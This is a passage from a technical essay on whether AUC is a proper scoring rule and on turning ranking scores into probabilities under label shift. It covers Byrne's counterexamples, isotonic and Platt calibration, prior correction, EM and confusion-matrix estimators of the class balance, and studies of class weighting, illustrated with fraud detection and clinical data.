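(If all the cases fall in one class, every aᵢ is zero and AUC is ½, the value Byrne assigns in that case.) The forecaster chooses the ranking before seeing the outcomes, so her expected AUC has the same formula with E[aᵢ] in place of aᵢ. The sum is largest when the cases with the largest E[aᵢ] have the largest ρᵢ. She therefore maximizes expected AUC by ranking the cases by E[Yᵢ / (n₁n₀)], whereas the true ranking orders them by E[Yᵢ]. For the four payments, E[aᵢ] is 6/48, 6/48, 7/48 and 1/48, which puts payment 3 first.

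Unlike AUC, the count of correctly ordered pairs (the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney statistic) has no divisor, so the true ranking always maximizes its expected value. Byrne concludes that this count is strictly proper for rankings, but AUC is not.

### Frauds that come in clusters

Byrne calls the example "rather contrived", but the same effect can occur whenever frauds come in clusters. Suppose a bank handles 1,000 payments a day, 50 of them from one online shop. On 2% of days a data breach makes all 50 fraudulent, and on the other days none of them are. One other payment each day has a 1% chance of being fraudulent, independently of the shop's payments, and the rest are never fraudulent.

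The true ranking puts the shop's payments first, because each has a 2% chance of being a fraud. On days with at least one fraud, this ranking has an average AUC of 0.984, but putting the single payment first raises the average to 0.999. If the single payment is the only fraud, ranking the shop's payments above it misorders 50 of the day's 999 pairs. If the shop's payments are the frauds, ranking the single payment above them misorders only 50 of 47,500 pairs.

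A bank that averages daily AUCs would therefore prefer the wrong ranking. In this example, a single AUC over a year of payments favors the true ranking again, because the number of frauds varies proportionally much less from year to year than from day to day.

### When the forecaster doubts her model

In Byrne's second counterexample, a forecaster has to rank 100 cases, 10 of which have a feature U. She thinks two models are equally likely to be correct. The cases are independent within each model, so the outcomes are linked only by her uncertainty about which model is correct.

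| | Chance of a positive with U | Chance of a positive without U |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.675 | 0.70 |

Given her beliefs, the true ranking puts the cases without U first. Its expected AUC is 0.496, compared with 0.504 for the opposite ranking.

The cause is again the number of pairs. Under model A about half the cases are positive, so there are roughly 2,500 pairs (49 × 51). Under model B only 9 or 10 cases are negative, so there are roughly 860. Each pair therefore counts almost three times as much under B. The difference between the two groups is only twice as large under A (0.10 compared with 0.05), which doesn't offset the smaller weight of each pair.

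The gain from misreporting is less than 0.01, and Byrne had to make the two models very different to get it. He takes this as a sign that a weak, realistic condition might make AUC proper for rankings, perhaps a limit on how strongly the outcomes depend on each other, but he leaves the question open.

### Forecasts made one at a time

AUC fails much worse if the forecaster learns each outcome before ranking the next case. She can then place each new case above all the known negatives and below all the known positives. Whatever the outcome, every positive still outranks every negative.

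For example, a forecaster could score the first payment 0.5 and each later one at the midpoint between the highest-scoring honest payment and the lowest-scoring fraud so far. Until she has seen an honest payment she uses 0 as the lower limit, and until she has seen a fraud she uses 1 as the upper limit. If the payments are honest, fraudulent, honest and fraudulent, her scores are 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.6875. Both frauds score higher than both honest payments, so her AUC is 1. She would get the same AUC if coin tosses decided the outcomes, so she needs no knowledge of fraud.

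This trick doesn't work on the Brier score. If every outcome is a fair coin toss, a forecast of p has an expected Brier score of (p − ½)² + ¼, so any forecast other than ½ has a worse expected score.

The trick isn't possible with a fixed model either, because its scores don't depend on earlier outcomes. But Byrne points out that the problem returns if the forecaster can change the model after each case. A bank that retrains its detector often should therefore calculate a separate AUC for each version rather than combine scores from different versions into one ranking.

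### Two conditions that make AUC proper for rankings

AUC is strictly proper for rankings if the forecaster knows in advance how many cases will be positive. If exactly r of the n cases are positive in every possible outcome, then

E[aᵢ] = E[Yᵢ] / (r(n − r)).

Every case has the same divisor, so ranking by E[aᵢ] is the same as ranking by the true probabilities. Byrne gives the example of a Kaggle contest in which competitors predicted which of 8,960 possible links in a social network existed. The organizers told them that exactly half did, so no competitor could gain by betting on an outcome with an unusual number of links.

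Independent outcomes are also enough. Take two cases, i and j, and let k and l be the numbers of positives and negatives among all the other cases. If i and j have the same outcome, then aᵢ and aⱼ are equal. If exactly one of them is positive, there are k + 1 positives and l + 1 negatives in total. In both situations,

aᵢ − aⱼ = (Yᵢ − Yⱼ) / ((k + 1)(l + 1)).

If the outcomes are independent, the numerator tells us nothing about the denominator, so the expectation splits into a product:

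E[aᵢ] − E[aⱼ] = (qᵢ − qⱼ) × E[1 / ((k + 1)(l + 1))].

The last factor is always positive, so E[aᵢ] is larger than E[aⱼ] exactly when qᵢ is larger than qⱼ. The true ranking therefore has the highest expected AUC.

Byrne warns that forecasters rarely believe outcomes are independent, because independence would mean they learn nothing about the other outcomes from seeing some of them. For example, if a bank that doesn't know the current fraud rate finds many frauds in the morning, it should raise its forecast for the afternoon.

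Another of his theorems covers this situation, where the outcomes depend on some unknown quantity. If the true ranking is the same at every value of that quantity, and has the highest expected AUC at each one, then AUC is still proper for rankings. The proof only has to average over the unknown quantity, because if E[aᵢ] is at least as large as E[aⱼ] at every value, it is also at least as large on average.

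Under label shift, an unknown class balance meets both requirements. At any given fraud rate, the outcomes of separately sampled payments are independent, so the true ranking has the highest expected AUC. That ranking orders payments by likelihood ratio, which doesn't depend on the fraud rate. The bank therefore has no reason to misreport its ranking just because it doesn't know the fraud rate.

The uncertainty in Byrne's second counterexample differs from label shift, which multiplies the odds of every case by the same number. Going from model A to model B multiplies the odds by 28.5 for cases with U and by 9 for cases without it, which reverses their order.

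### How far this covers ordinary training

Ordinary training meets these conditions if the bank samples payments independently from a large population and applies the same model to each one. The average AUC of such samples then has a simple relationship to the AUC of the whole population. If c = πⁿ + (1 − π)ⁿ is the chance that all n payments in a sample belong to one class, then

expected sample AUC = (1 − c) × population AUC + c/2.

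For samples of 500 payments at a fraud rate of one in a thousand, c is 0.61, so a detector with a population AUC of 0.9 would have an average sample AUC of only 0.66. But expected sample AUC increases linearly with population AUC, so the model with the highest population AUC also has the highest expected sample AUC.

The batches in the earlier training recipe also pass the test. Each contains 64 positives and 64 negatives, so the divisor is always 4,096 and every pair has the same weight.

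Training data can still violate independence, for example when a data set contains several payments from one copied card or several scans of one patient. The distortion is greatest when someone averages AUC over small groups in which the number of positives varies a lot. In a large test set of many unrelated cards or patients, the divisor varies little relative to its size, so the distortion should be small.

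Even with independent data, AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose three kinds of payment have fraud probabilities of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. Scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 have the highest possible AUC, and so do scores of 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0003. More data would make the order more certain, but both sets of scores would still have the same AUC. A bank that blocks every payment with a score above 0.05 would block all three kinds with the first set and none with the second.

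The surrogate loss can determine more about the scores than AUC does. As the previous section showed, the pairwise logistic loss is lowest when the scores equal the log of the likelihood ratio plus any constant. A flexible model with enough data would therefore learn the correct order and spacing of the cases, but not the constant. The squared hinge loss used in the training recipe doesn't give this spacing. The next section explains how to turn either kind of score into probabilities.

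AUC can identify the true probabilities if the bank considers only calibrated models. A model with the highest possible AUC can't give the same forecast to two cases with different true probabilities, or rank them in the wrong order. All cases with the same forecast therefore have the same true probability, and because the model is calibrated, the forecast equals that probability. This result covers only the best possible model, so Hand's objection still applies to comparing two imperfect models, even if both are calibrated.

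### How a medical review classifies AUC

Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 performance measures and rated AUC more favorably than Byrne does. They use "proper" and "strictly proper" in the usual way. They call a proper measure semi-proper if other forecasts can score as well as the correct probabilities, and they call a measure improper if wrong probabilities can score better. They class the Brier score and log loss as strictly proper, AUC as semi-proper, and accuracy at a fixed threshold as improper unless that threshold is 0.5.

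The preprint illustrates these classes with a simulation. Van Calster and colleagues generated 2,000 data sets of 1,000 patients each, with about 30% of patients positive, and drew each patient's outcome from a known probability. They then scored the true probabilities and ten distorted versions. The table shows the average results for the true probabilities and four of the distortions, with accuracy measured at a threshold of 10%.

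| Forecasts | AUC | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.746 | 0.177 | 0.408 |
| Pushed toward 0 if below 10%, toward 1 otherwise | 0.746 | 0.442 | 0.408 |
| Pushed toward 0 if below 50%, toward 1 otherwise | 0.746 | 0.232 | 0.737 |
| 0.04 added or subtracted at random | 0.737 | 0.180 | 0.414 |
| One of the model's four weights too large | 0.733 | 0.185 | 0.467 |

No distortion has a higher AUC than the true probabilities, but two in the table have the same AUC. One of these turns a 10% risk into a forecast of 91% and predicts about two and a half times as many positives as there are, yet it has a higher AUC than forecasts that are always within 0.04 of the true probabilities. An improper measure such as accuracy can even score a distorted model above the true probabilities. In the accuracy column, one distorted model gets 0.737, while the true probabilities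 get 0.408.

These results agree with Byrne's. The simulation draws every outcome independently, and Byrne proves that when outcomes are independent, no forecast can have a higher expected AUC than the true probabilities. In his terms, AUC is then proper for the probabilities but not strictly proper, which is what Van Calster and colleagues mean by semi-proper. Their definition doesn't mention independence, but when outcomes are dependent, AUC can be improper even by that definition, as it is for the four payments in Byrne's example.

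Independence is a reasonable assumption for most groups of patients, so "semi-proper" is a fair label in the setting that the review covers. The assumption is less safe for fraud, or for an infectious disease that spreads between the patients in a study. The review recommends reporting AUC, but always with a calibration plot (which compares the forecasts with observed frequencies), a measure of clinical usefulness, and a plot of the forecasts in each class.

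Other medical statisticians call AUC just "proper". Blanche, Kattan and Gerds (2019), in *The c-index is not proper for the evaluation of t-year predicted risks*, use the word for a version of AUC based on whether patients have died by a fixed date, but not for the concordance index, which measures whether patients with higher predicted risks die sooner.

The concordance index can favor a wrong ranking even when patients are independent. Suppose patient A has a 40% chance of dying in year 9 and otherwise lives to year 30, while patient B has a 30% chance of dying in year 1 and otherwise dies in year 11. Patient A has the higher ten-year risk, but patient B dies first 72% of the time. The concordance index therefore favors ranking B above A, which is the wrong order for predicting ten-year risk.

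## Turning scores into probabilities at a new class balance

A bank that trains its detector on AUC gets a ranking of payments, and any increasing transformation of the scores gives the same ranking. To decide whether to block a payment with a score of 2.3, the bank has to know which transformation turns scores into fraud probabilities. The surrogate loss provides part of this information, and the bank can get the rest from labeled payments kept out of training. It then uses a short formula to adjust the probabilities to the live fraud rate.

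### What the pairwise losses determine

Let r(x) = f₁(x)/f₀(x) be the likelihood ratio. An earlier section showed that the pairwise logistic loss is lowest when the scores of any two payments, with features x and x′, differ by log r(x) − log r(x′). So with unlimited data and a flexible model, the best score s(x) is log r(x) plus an unknown constant that is the same for every payment.

Menon and Williamson prove the same result but write it as the log odds plus a constant. This is equivalent because the log odds at any class balance differ from log r(x) only by a constant. Their theorem also covers the pairwise exponential loss, whose best score is half the log likelihood ratio plus a constant.

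Pairwise squared loss works differently, because no set of scores gives every pair its best margin. Let a and b be the average scores of frauds and honest payments. Raising the score of payments with features x helps the pairs in which they are the fraud and hurts the pairs in which they are honest. At the minimum the two effects cancel:

f₁(x)(1 − s(x) + b) = f₀(x)(1 − a + s(x)).

Let h(x) = f₁(x)/(f₁(x) + f₀(x)), the probability of fraud in a population with equal numbers of both classes. Solving for the score gives

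s(x) = (a − 1) + (2 − a + b) h(x).

The best score is an increasing linear function of the probability at a 50:50 balance. Its slope is between 1 and 2 because the average scores of the two classes are never more than 1 apart at the minimum.

For example, suppose there are three kinds of payment.

| Kind | Share of frauds | Share of honest payments | Probability at 50:50 | Logistic score | Squared-loss score |
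|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 10% | 60% | 0.14 | −1.79 | 0 |
| Medium risk | 30% | 30% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.53 |
| High risk | 60% | 10% | 0.86 | 1.79 | 1.05 |

Adding a constant to either column of scores leaves the loss unchanged. For squared loss, the bank can convert each score s into a probability using only the two class averages. The formula is h = (1 − a + s)/(2 − a + b), where a and b are the average scores of the positive and negative classes and h is the probability of the positive class when the two classes are equally common.

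Menon and Williamson prove that for losses like this one, the best score is an increasing function of the probability, and that the function depends on the data. They don't give the linear form, but putting squared loss into their general condition gives the same line as above. In their simulations the relationship changes from one data set to the next, partly because the slope changes and partly because they plot the scores against probabilities at each data set's own class balance, which gives a straight line only when that balance is 50:50.

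The squared hinge loss in the training recipe has no such formula. The likelihood ratio still rises with the score, but the shape of the curve depends on the data.

All of this assumes a flexible model. The earlier model with two warning signs, A and B, can only add up one weight for each sign. Trained on pairwise logistic loss, it scores payments with only sign A 0.66 higher than payments with neither sign, but their log likelihood ratio is 2.22 higher. Adding a constant to every score can't correct this difference. The model also gives its highest score to payments with both signs, although they are less risky than payments with either sign alone, and no increasing function of the score can correct that order.

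### Calibrating scores on held-out data

The bank can avoid relying on these formulas by measuring how often payments with a given score turn out to be frauds. It should use held-out payments for this. A model usually separates the cases it was trained on better than new ones, so probabilities based on the training scores would be too extreme.

John Platt proposed a simple method for support vector machines in 1999. It fits a logistic regression with the score as its only feature:

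p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(αs + β))),

where α and β minimize log loss on the held-out data. This suits the pairwise logistic loss well, since a flexible model needs only the missing constant β, with α equal to 1. After exponential loss, α should be 2. If β is the only unknown and the bank knows its live fraud rate, it doesn't even need labels. It can choose the β that makes the average probability over live payments equal that rate.

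Platt's curve fits squared-loss scores less well. If three payments have probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 at a 50:50 class balance, the gaps between their squared-loss scores are in the ratio 0.40 to 0.09. The gaps between their log odds are 2.20 and 2.40, so no single α fits both gaps.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. Among all such functions, it picks the one with the lowest squared error. The usual algorithm, pool adjacent violators, sorts the cases by score and gives each positive a 1 and each negative a 0. Whenever a value is higher than the next one, the algorithm replaces both with their average, repeating until the values never fall. In the five-case example, the labels from the lowest score to the highest are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1. The third is higher than the fourth, so the algorithm pools them, and the probabilities become 0, 0, ½,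 ½, 1.

As *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* notes, this is equivalent to computing the convex hull of the ROC curve. The hull follows a string stretched over the top of the curve, bridging every dent. The five-case curve has a dent at a false positive rate of 1/3 and a true positive rate of 1/2, which the hull bridges with a line from (0, 1/2) to (1/3, 1). The line's slope of 1.5 is the likelihood ratio of the two pooled cases, since they include half of the positives and a third of the negatives. Multiplying this ratio by the prior odds of 2 to 3 gives odds of 1, or a probability of 1/2.

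Replacing the dent in the ROC curve with a straight line raises the AUC on these five cases from 5/6 to 11/12, because the pair that was in the wrong order is now tied. The hull doesn't depend on the class balance, so if the bank reweights its frauds and honest payments, isotonic regression still produces the same groups of payments, and only each group's odds of fraud change.

Here is what isotonic regression does to the two-sign model, using the same 100 frauds and 100 honest payments as before.

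| Warning signs | Score | Actual share of frauds | Probability after isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| A only | 0.66 | 80% | 69% |
| B only | 1.38 | 70% | 69% |
| Both | 2.04 | 50% | 69% |

The result is calibrated, because 69% of the payments with a forecast of 69% are frauds. But the model can no longer distinguish payments with only sign A from payments with both signs, and calibration can't restore information that the ranking has lost.

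Isotonic regression can also overfit. *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (Menon, Jiang and colleagues, 2012) points out that if the highest-scoring case is positive, every new case with at least that score gets a probability of 1. This matters a great deal when positives are rare once the classifier is deployed. Suppose the top group contains 30 of the bank's 1,000 held-out frauds and none of its 1,000 honest payments. Even if 0.3% of all honest payments score that high, a sample of 1,000 has a 5% chance of containing none. The likelihood ratio would then be only 10 (3% / 0.3%), and at a live fraud rate of one in a thousand the probability of fraud would be about 1%, not the 100% that isotonic regression gives. Honest payments are plentiful, so the bank should use far more than 1,000 of them to calibrate the highest scores.

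### Training on ranking, then calibrating

Menon and colleagues combined the two steps by training a linear score on pairwise logistic loss with regularization, then fitting isotonic regression to the scores. They interpolated between the fitted points to get probabilities for new cases. This relies on the previous section's result that a calibrated model with the best possible ranking must give the true probabilities. The method also allows for cases where a weighted sum of the features ranks correctly but the logistic curve has the wrong shape.

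They first tested this on artificial data in which the probability of a positive was a on one side of a line and 1 − a on the other. With 1,000 training cases, logistic regression estimated the probabilities badly for intermediate values of a, because its curve can't level off at a and 1 − a. Applying isotonic regression to the logistic regression's output removed most of the error, and training on ranking first gave a small further improvement.

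They then used three real data sets. The first has 8,668 hospital cases, and the task is to predict errors in following up on test results. The second comes from a 1998 contest about whom to ask for donations by mail, with 96,367 people in the test set. The third is GCAT, a collection of 23,149 texts. They labeled only some of the positives in it and treated most of the remaining texts as unlabeled.

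| Method | Hospital: squared error | Hospital: AUC | Donations: profit | GCAT: squared error | GCAT: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.0458 | 0.7066 | $13,338 | 0.0579 | 0.9836 |
| Logistic regression, then isotonic | 0.0461 | 0.7066 | $12,862 | 0.0423 | 0.9836 |
| Ranking and regression losses combined | 0.0461 | 0.7045 | $13,250 | 0.0557 | 0.9825 |
| Ranking loss, then isotonic | 0.0460 | 0.7081 | $13,671 | 0.0419 | 0.9831 |

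The large improvement is on GCAT, and nearly all of it comes from calibration. Isotonic regression lowered the squared error of logistic regression by 0.0156, and switching to the ranking loss lowered it by another 0.0004, well within the reported variation of about 0.002. On the hospital data, ordinary logistic regression had the lowest squared error. The ranking method earned $333 more than logistic regression from the donation campaign, but this result comes from one test set, and adding isotonic regression to logistic regression lowered the profit by $476.

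Menon and colleagues also claim that after isotonic regression, the squared error on the training set is at most ½√(π(1 − π)(1 − AUC)), but a random ranking is a counterexample. With equal classes, its AUC is ½, so the bound is 0.18. Isotonic regression on a long random list gives probabilities near 0.5, with a squared error near 0.25. The proof assumes that all misordered pairs come from one block of positives placed below one block of negatives, which isn't the worst case.

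These experiments support calibrating on labeled data, whatever the training loss. They don't test a change of class balance, which needs one more step.

### Prior correction

Suppose a calibrated model gives a case the probability p₀ at the class balance π₀, and the bank wants the probability p₁ at a new balance π₁. By Bayes' rule, the odds at each balance are the prior odds multiplied by the same likelihood ratio r:

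p₀/(1 − p₀) = π₀/(1 − π₀) × r and p₁/(1 − p₁) = π₁/(1 − π₁) × r.

Dividing one equation by the other removes r:

p₁/(1 − p₁) = p₀/(1 − p₀) × [π₁/(1 − π₁)] / [π₀/(1 − π₀)].

This is prior correction. For example, take a probability of 0.30 at a balance of 0.5, and move it to a balance of 0.01:

1. The old odds are 0.30/0.70 = 0.4286.
2. The prior odds fall from 1 to 0.01/0.99 = 1/99.
3. The new odds are 0.4286/99 = 0.00433.
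4. The new probability is 0.00433/1.00433, or about 0.0043.

Multiplying every probability by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 gives badly wrong results for high probabilities. It would turn 0.99 into 0.02, while the correct answer is 0.50.

Prior correction adds the same constant to every case's log odds, so it doesn't change the ranking. In Platt's method, it changes only the intercept, β. For a bank that trains on balanced data but sees one fraudulent payment in a thousand in live traffic, the constant is −6.9. The bank can also leave the probabilities uncorrected and move the threshold instead. To block payments with at least a 5% chance of fraud in live traffic, it would block those with an uncorrected probability above 0.981.

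Small calibration errors near the top of the balanced scale become large ones in live traffic. Balanced probabilities of 0.98 and 0.99 correspond to live probabilities of 4.7% and 9.0%. The bank therefore needs accurate calibration there and much less accuracy elsewhere. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* argues that a model has to be calibrated only over the range of thresholds that the possible class balances imply. If the bank blocks at 5% and expects a fraud rate between 0.05% and 0.5%, that range runs from about 0.91 to 0.99 on the balanced scale.

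Prior correction also works for restricted models. Under label shift, the distribution of scores within each class stays the same, so the derivation holds with the score in place of the features. In the two-sign example, correcting the 69% for payments with any warning sign to a fraud rate of one in a thousand gives 0.23%, which is the share of such payments in live traffic that would be frauds.

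The derivation does not depend on how the model was trained. The bank can train on log loss with balanced classes, calibrate on held-out payments, and adjust the probabilities to any fraud rate. Dividing a calibrated log-loss model's odds by the prior odds gives the likelihood ratio, so a change in class balance is no reason to give up log loss. This removes much of the case for AUC. AUC training may still rank cases better, but the evidence for that is mixed.

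### Estimating an unknown class balance

Prior correction needs the new class balance, which the bank may not know. If the change is a label shift, the bank can estimate the new balance from unlabeled payments.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use the model's error rates. The share of live payments that set off an alarm is a mixture of the true and false positive rates, as in the earlier check for label shift. Solving for the fraud rate gives

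q = (alarm rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate).

With more than two classes, the method inverts a table of error rates called a confusion matrix. Epidemiologists used a similar estimator for screening tests in 1966. The scores don't have to be calibrated or even be probabilities, so the method works directly on a model trained on AUC. The bank can also replace the three rates with the average scores of live payments, known honest payments and known frauds, so it doesn't have to choose a threshold.

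The estimate is noisy when frauds are rare. With a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, the bank would need to measure the false positive rate on about 1.6 million honest payments for the estimate to have a standard error of 0.02 percentage points, a fifth of the live fraud rate. With a stricter threshold that gives rates of 60% and 1%, it would need about 700,000 honest payments.

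Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker proposed another method in 2002, which uses the probabilities themselves. It is an example of expectation maximization, or EM, and repeats two steps:

1. Start with the old class balance as the estimate, and use prior correction to move every live payment's probability to that estimate.
2. Take the average of the corrected probabilities as the new estimate, and return to step 1 until it stops changing.

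In live traffic with a fraud rate of 2%, the low-, medium- and high-risk payments from the table above make up 59%, 30% and 11% of the total. Starting from 50%, EM's estimates of the fraud rate fall to 33%, 23% and 16%, and eventually converge to 2%. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) proves that the likelihood EM maximizes is concave. It therefore has no local maxima below the global maximum, and any standard optimizer can replace EM.

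However, EM uses maximum likelihood with the model's outputs substituted for the true probabilities, as *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes it. Suppose an overconfident model gives the three kinds of payment 0.05, 0.50 and 0.95 instead of 0.14, 0.50 and 0.86. EM then estimates a fraud rate of 12% instead of 2%. The confusion-matrix method still gives 2%, because it measures how the scores relate to the actual classes instead of assuming they are true probabilities.

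Alexandari and colleagues found the same weakness in real data. They applied a large artificial label shift to CIFAR-10, a collection of images in ten classes, and estimated the ratio of each class's new share to its old share. The table gives the median squared error of the estimates with 8,000 labeled and 8,000 unlabeled images. The confusion-matrix column uses the version based on average probabilities.

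| Calibration | EM | Confusion matrix |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00795 | 0.00092 |
| One slope for all classes | 0.00693 | 0.00091 |
| One slope, plus a constant for each class | 0.00022 | 0.00104 |

Without calibration, EM's error was almost nine times that of the confusion-matrix method. Calibrating with a slope alone, known as temperature scaling, hardly helped, because it can leave the average probability of a class too high or too low. After the constants were added, the confusion-matrix method's error was nearly five times EM's. With two classes, calibrating with a slope and constants is the same as Platt scaling.

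The pattern was less clear on photographs of retinas, graded by the severity of diabetic eye disease. When the share of healthy eyes rose from 73% to 90%, calibration with constants cut EM's error from 0.057 to 0.010 with 1,500 labeled images. When the share fell to 50%, calibration raised EM's error from 0.35 to 0.40 with 500 labeled images. EM was still more accurate than the confusion matrix in that case, with or without calibration. All of these data sets have at least five classes, so they provide little evidence about estimating a fraud rate of one in a thousand.

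Lipton and colleagues used their estimates to retrain the model with new class weights, while Alexandari and colleagues used theirs to apply prior correction to the existing model. Prior correction takes much less computation, and Alexandari and colleagues point to evidence that reweighting works less well than expected for deep networks. But they warn that correcting uncalibrated predictions can reduce accuracy.

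I would calibrate first and then run both methods. If they give similar fraud rates, the bank can use EM's estimate. If they differ by more than sampling error, either the calibration is poor or the change isn't a label shift.

### When the change isn't label shift

Both methods return a number whether or not label shift holds. A negative estimate from the confusion matrix is one warning sign that it doesn't. If the false positive rate is 5% and only 4% of live payments are flagged, the formula gives a fraud rate below zero. Lipton and colleagues replace negative values with zero, since they can occur by chance when a class is rare, but a value far below zero needs another explanation. If the true and false positive rates are nearly equal, the formula divides by a number close to zero, and the result is meaningless even under label shift. Lipton and colleagues skip the correction then.

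They also suggest reweighting the labeled data to the estimated class balance and comparing its features with those of the live data. If fraudulent payments average $400, honest payments average $60, and the estimated fraud rate is 2%, live payments should average about $67. If they average $95, and sampling error can't explain the difference, something other than the class balance has changed. Lipton and colleagues use a kernel test, which compares many such averages at once.

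EM stops only when the corrected probabilities average to the estimated fraud rate, so checking that the two match won't reveal a wrong estimate.

Sometimes no check on unlabeled data can detect the problem. In the earlier weather example, it rains on 90% of low-pressure days and 10% of high-pressure days. When the share of low-pressure days falls from 50% to 10%, the true share of rainy days falls to 18%. But 10% of the dry days in the old data had low pressure, so the new pressure readings look just like those from a season without rain. The confusion-matrix method and EM therefore both put the share of rainy days at zero, and the old pressure readings, once reweighted, match the new ones exactly. Prior correction would then change every forecast to zero, including the correct forecasts of 90%.

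You can detect this mistake only by checking the actual outcomes. If days are independent, there is a 98% chance of rain on at least one day in 20. The bank should likewise have investigators check a random sample of live payments before it trusts an estimated fraud rate. It should also add extra high-scoring payments, because a random sample will contain very few frauds.

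## Other training losses for an unknown class balance

Prior correction needs a figure for the new class balance, which the bank may not have when it has to choose a model. Some training methods try to prepare for an unknown balance by weighting the classes, guarding against the worst balance in a range, making AUC more robust, or training one model for many settings. These methods make different assumptions about what will change, and not all produce scores the bank can read as probabilities.

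### Class weighting and resampling

The usual way to handle rare positives is to give them more weight in training. Class weighting multiplies the loss on each positive by w₁ and on each negative by w₀. Random oversampling repeats positives until the classes are the same size, and random undersampling discards negatives.

If a case's true probability is q, the expected weighted log loss of a forecast p is

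−w₁ q log p − w₀(1 − q) log(1 − p),

which is lowest when p/(1 − p) = (w₁/w₀) × q/(1 − q). Weighting therefore adds log(w₁/w₀) to every case's log odds, just as prior correction would for a population where the prior odds are w₁/w₀ times as high. The weighted loss is strictly proper for that population, but not for the one the data came from. If 1% of cases are positive and the bank gives both classes equal total weight, the shift is log 99 = 4.6, and a case with a true probability of 1% gets a forecast of 50%.

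van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, measured this shift for logistic regression. They simulated 24 scenarios with 2,000 training sets each, balanced the classes by three methods, and tested the models on 100,000 new cases at the original balance. Their main measure was the calibration intercept, the constant that has to be added to a model's log odds to make its forecasts right on average. A negative value means that the forecasts are too high.

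| Share of positives | Intercept the formula predicts | Median intercept after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.6 | −4.5 or lower |
| 10% | −2.2 | −2.1 or lower |
| 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |

Without balancing, the median intercepts were between −0.05 and 0.03. Balancing never raised the median AUC, and undersampling often lowered it. In the smallest data sets, undersampling left about 25 positives and 25 negatives to train on.

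The same thing happened with real data on ovarian tumors. In the training set, 19.2% of the tumors were malignant, so the formula predicts an intercept of −1.44 after balancing. The actual intercepts were between −1.32 and −1.50. Every model had an AUC of about 0.8. At a threshold of 0.5, the model trained on the original data found only about 30% of the cancers, while the balanced models found about 70%. But lowering the first model's threshold to 0.192 had much the same effect, without distorting its probabilities.

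One of the three methods, SMOTE, creates artificial positives by interpolating between real ones. This changes the distribution of features among positives, so adding a constant to the log odds can't fully undo SMOTE's effect. In the simulations, SMOTE also made forecasts too extreme.

Later studies mostly agree. In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) tested six kinds of model in simulations. With 2% positives, balancing the classes raised the Brier score of logistic regression from 0.02 to between 0.15 and 0.19. It improved the AUC of support vector machines and random forests but lowered the AUC of XGBoost, a boosting program. Adding a constant to the log odds removed the average error but left some forecasts too extreme or too moderate. Correcting those would also require multiplying the log odds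 by a slope, as in Platt's method.

Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, repeated the comparison on ten clinical data sets with 605,842 patients. AUC fell by 0.002 with oversampling, 0.004 with undersampling and 0.01 with SMOTE. The Brier score got worse by 0.029 to 0.080.

All three studies tested their models at the original balance, where the formula predicts that balanced training will give forecasts that are too high. In a population with equal classes, the balanced models would have been the better calibrated ones. The results on ranking matter more to the bank, because it can correct a known shift but can't recover information that training failed to extract. These ranking results don't contradict Weiss and Provost's finding that balanced training sets help AUC. That finding is for a fixed number of training cases, while undersampling discards cases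 the bank already has.

### Training without the weights

Even a user who knows which weights matter may do better to leave them out of training. Autor, Caplin and colleagues tested this in *Misaligned by Design* (2025) on 91,324 chest X-rays and two collections of everyday images, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In most of the tests, they weighted errors on one class 99 times as heavily as errors on any other, as a hospital might if it considered a missed pneumonia 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

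One network was trained on the weighted log loss and another on ordinary log loss. The second network's class probabilities were then multiplied by the class weights and rescaled to add up to 1. Both networks were scored on the weighted loss, which only the first had trained on. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Class with extra weight | Weights in training | Weights applied afterwards | Reduction in loss |
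|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7% |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6% |
| Infiltration (a shadow on the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1% |
| None: all X-ray classes balanced | 0.723 | 0.696 | 4% |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27% |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15% |

Applying the weights afterwards gave a lower loss every time. The effect on the final classifications was smaller, and it averaged zero for two of the lung and heart conditions.

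The experiment also applies to label shift, because multiplying the loss on pneumonia by 99 is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to testing in a population where the odds of pneumonia are 99 times as high. Even with the new balance known in advance, training at the old balance and correcting the probabilities worked better than training at the new balance.

Autor and colleagues explain this by separating what a network learns from how it turns that knowledge into forecasts. Suppose a network gives a group of X-rays a 50% probability of pneumonia, but could learn to split them into equal groups with probabilities of 20% and 80%. Learning the split would reduce ordinary log loss by 28%. With a 99-to-1 weighting, the best forecast is 99% before the split, and 96% for one group and 99.7% for the other after it. The weighted loss falls by only 15%, so it rewards the network less for learning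 to tell the groups apart.

The argument works for probabilities in the middle of the range, but only 0.3% of the training X-rays showed pneumonia. If a network learns to split a group with a probability of 0.3% into groups with 0.1% and 0.5%, ordinary log loss falls by 3.6% and the weighted loss by 8.2%, so the weights increase the proportional benefit of learning. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen at extreme probabilities, but it makes their explanation doubtful for the X-rays, their leading example.

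Noise is another possible cause. The training set had only about 190 pneumonia images, and each counted as much as 99 others. About 95% of batches contained none, so the occasional pneumonia image would have caused a large update. Ordinary log loss avoids this, and the correction afterwards adds no noise.

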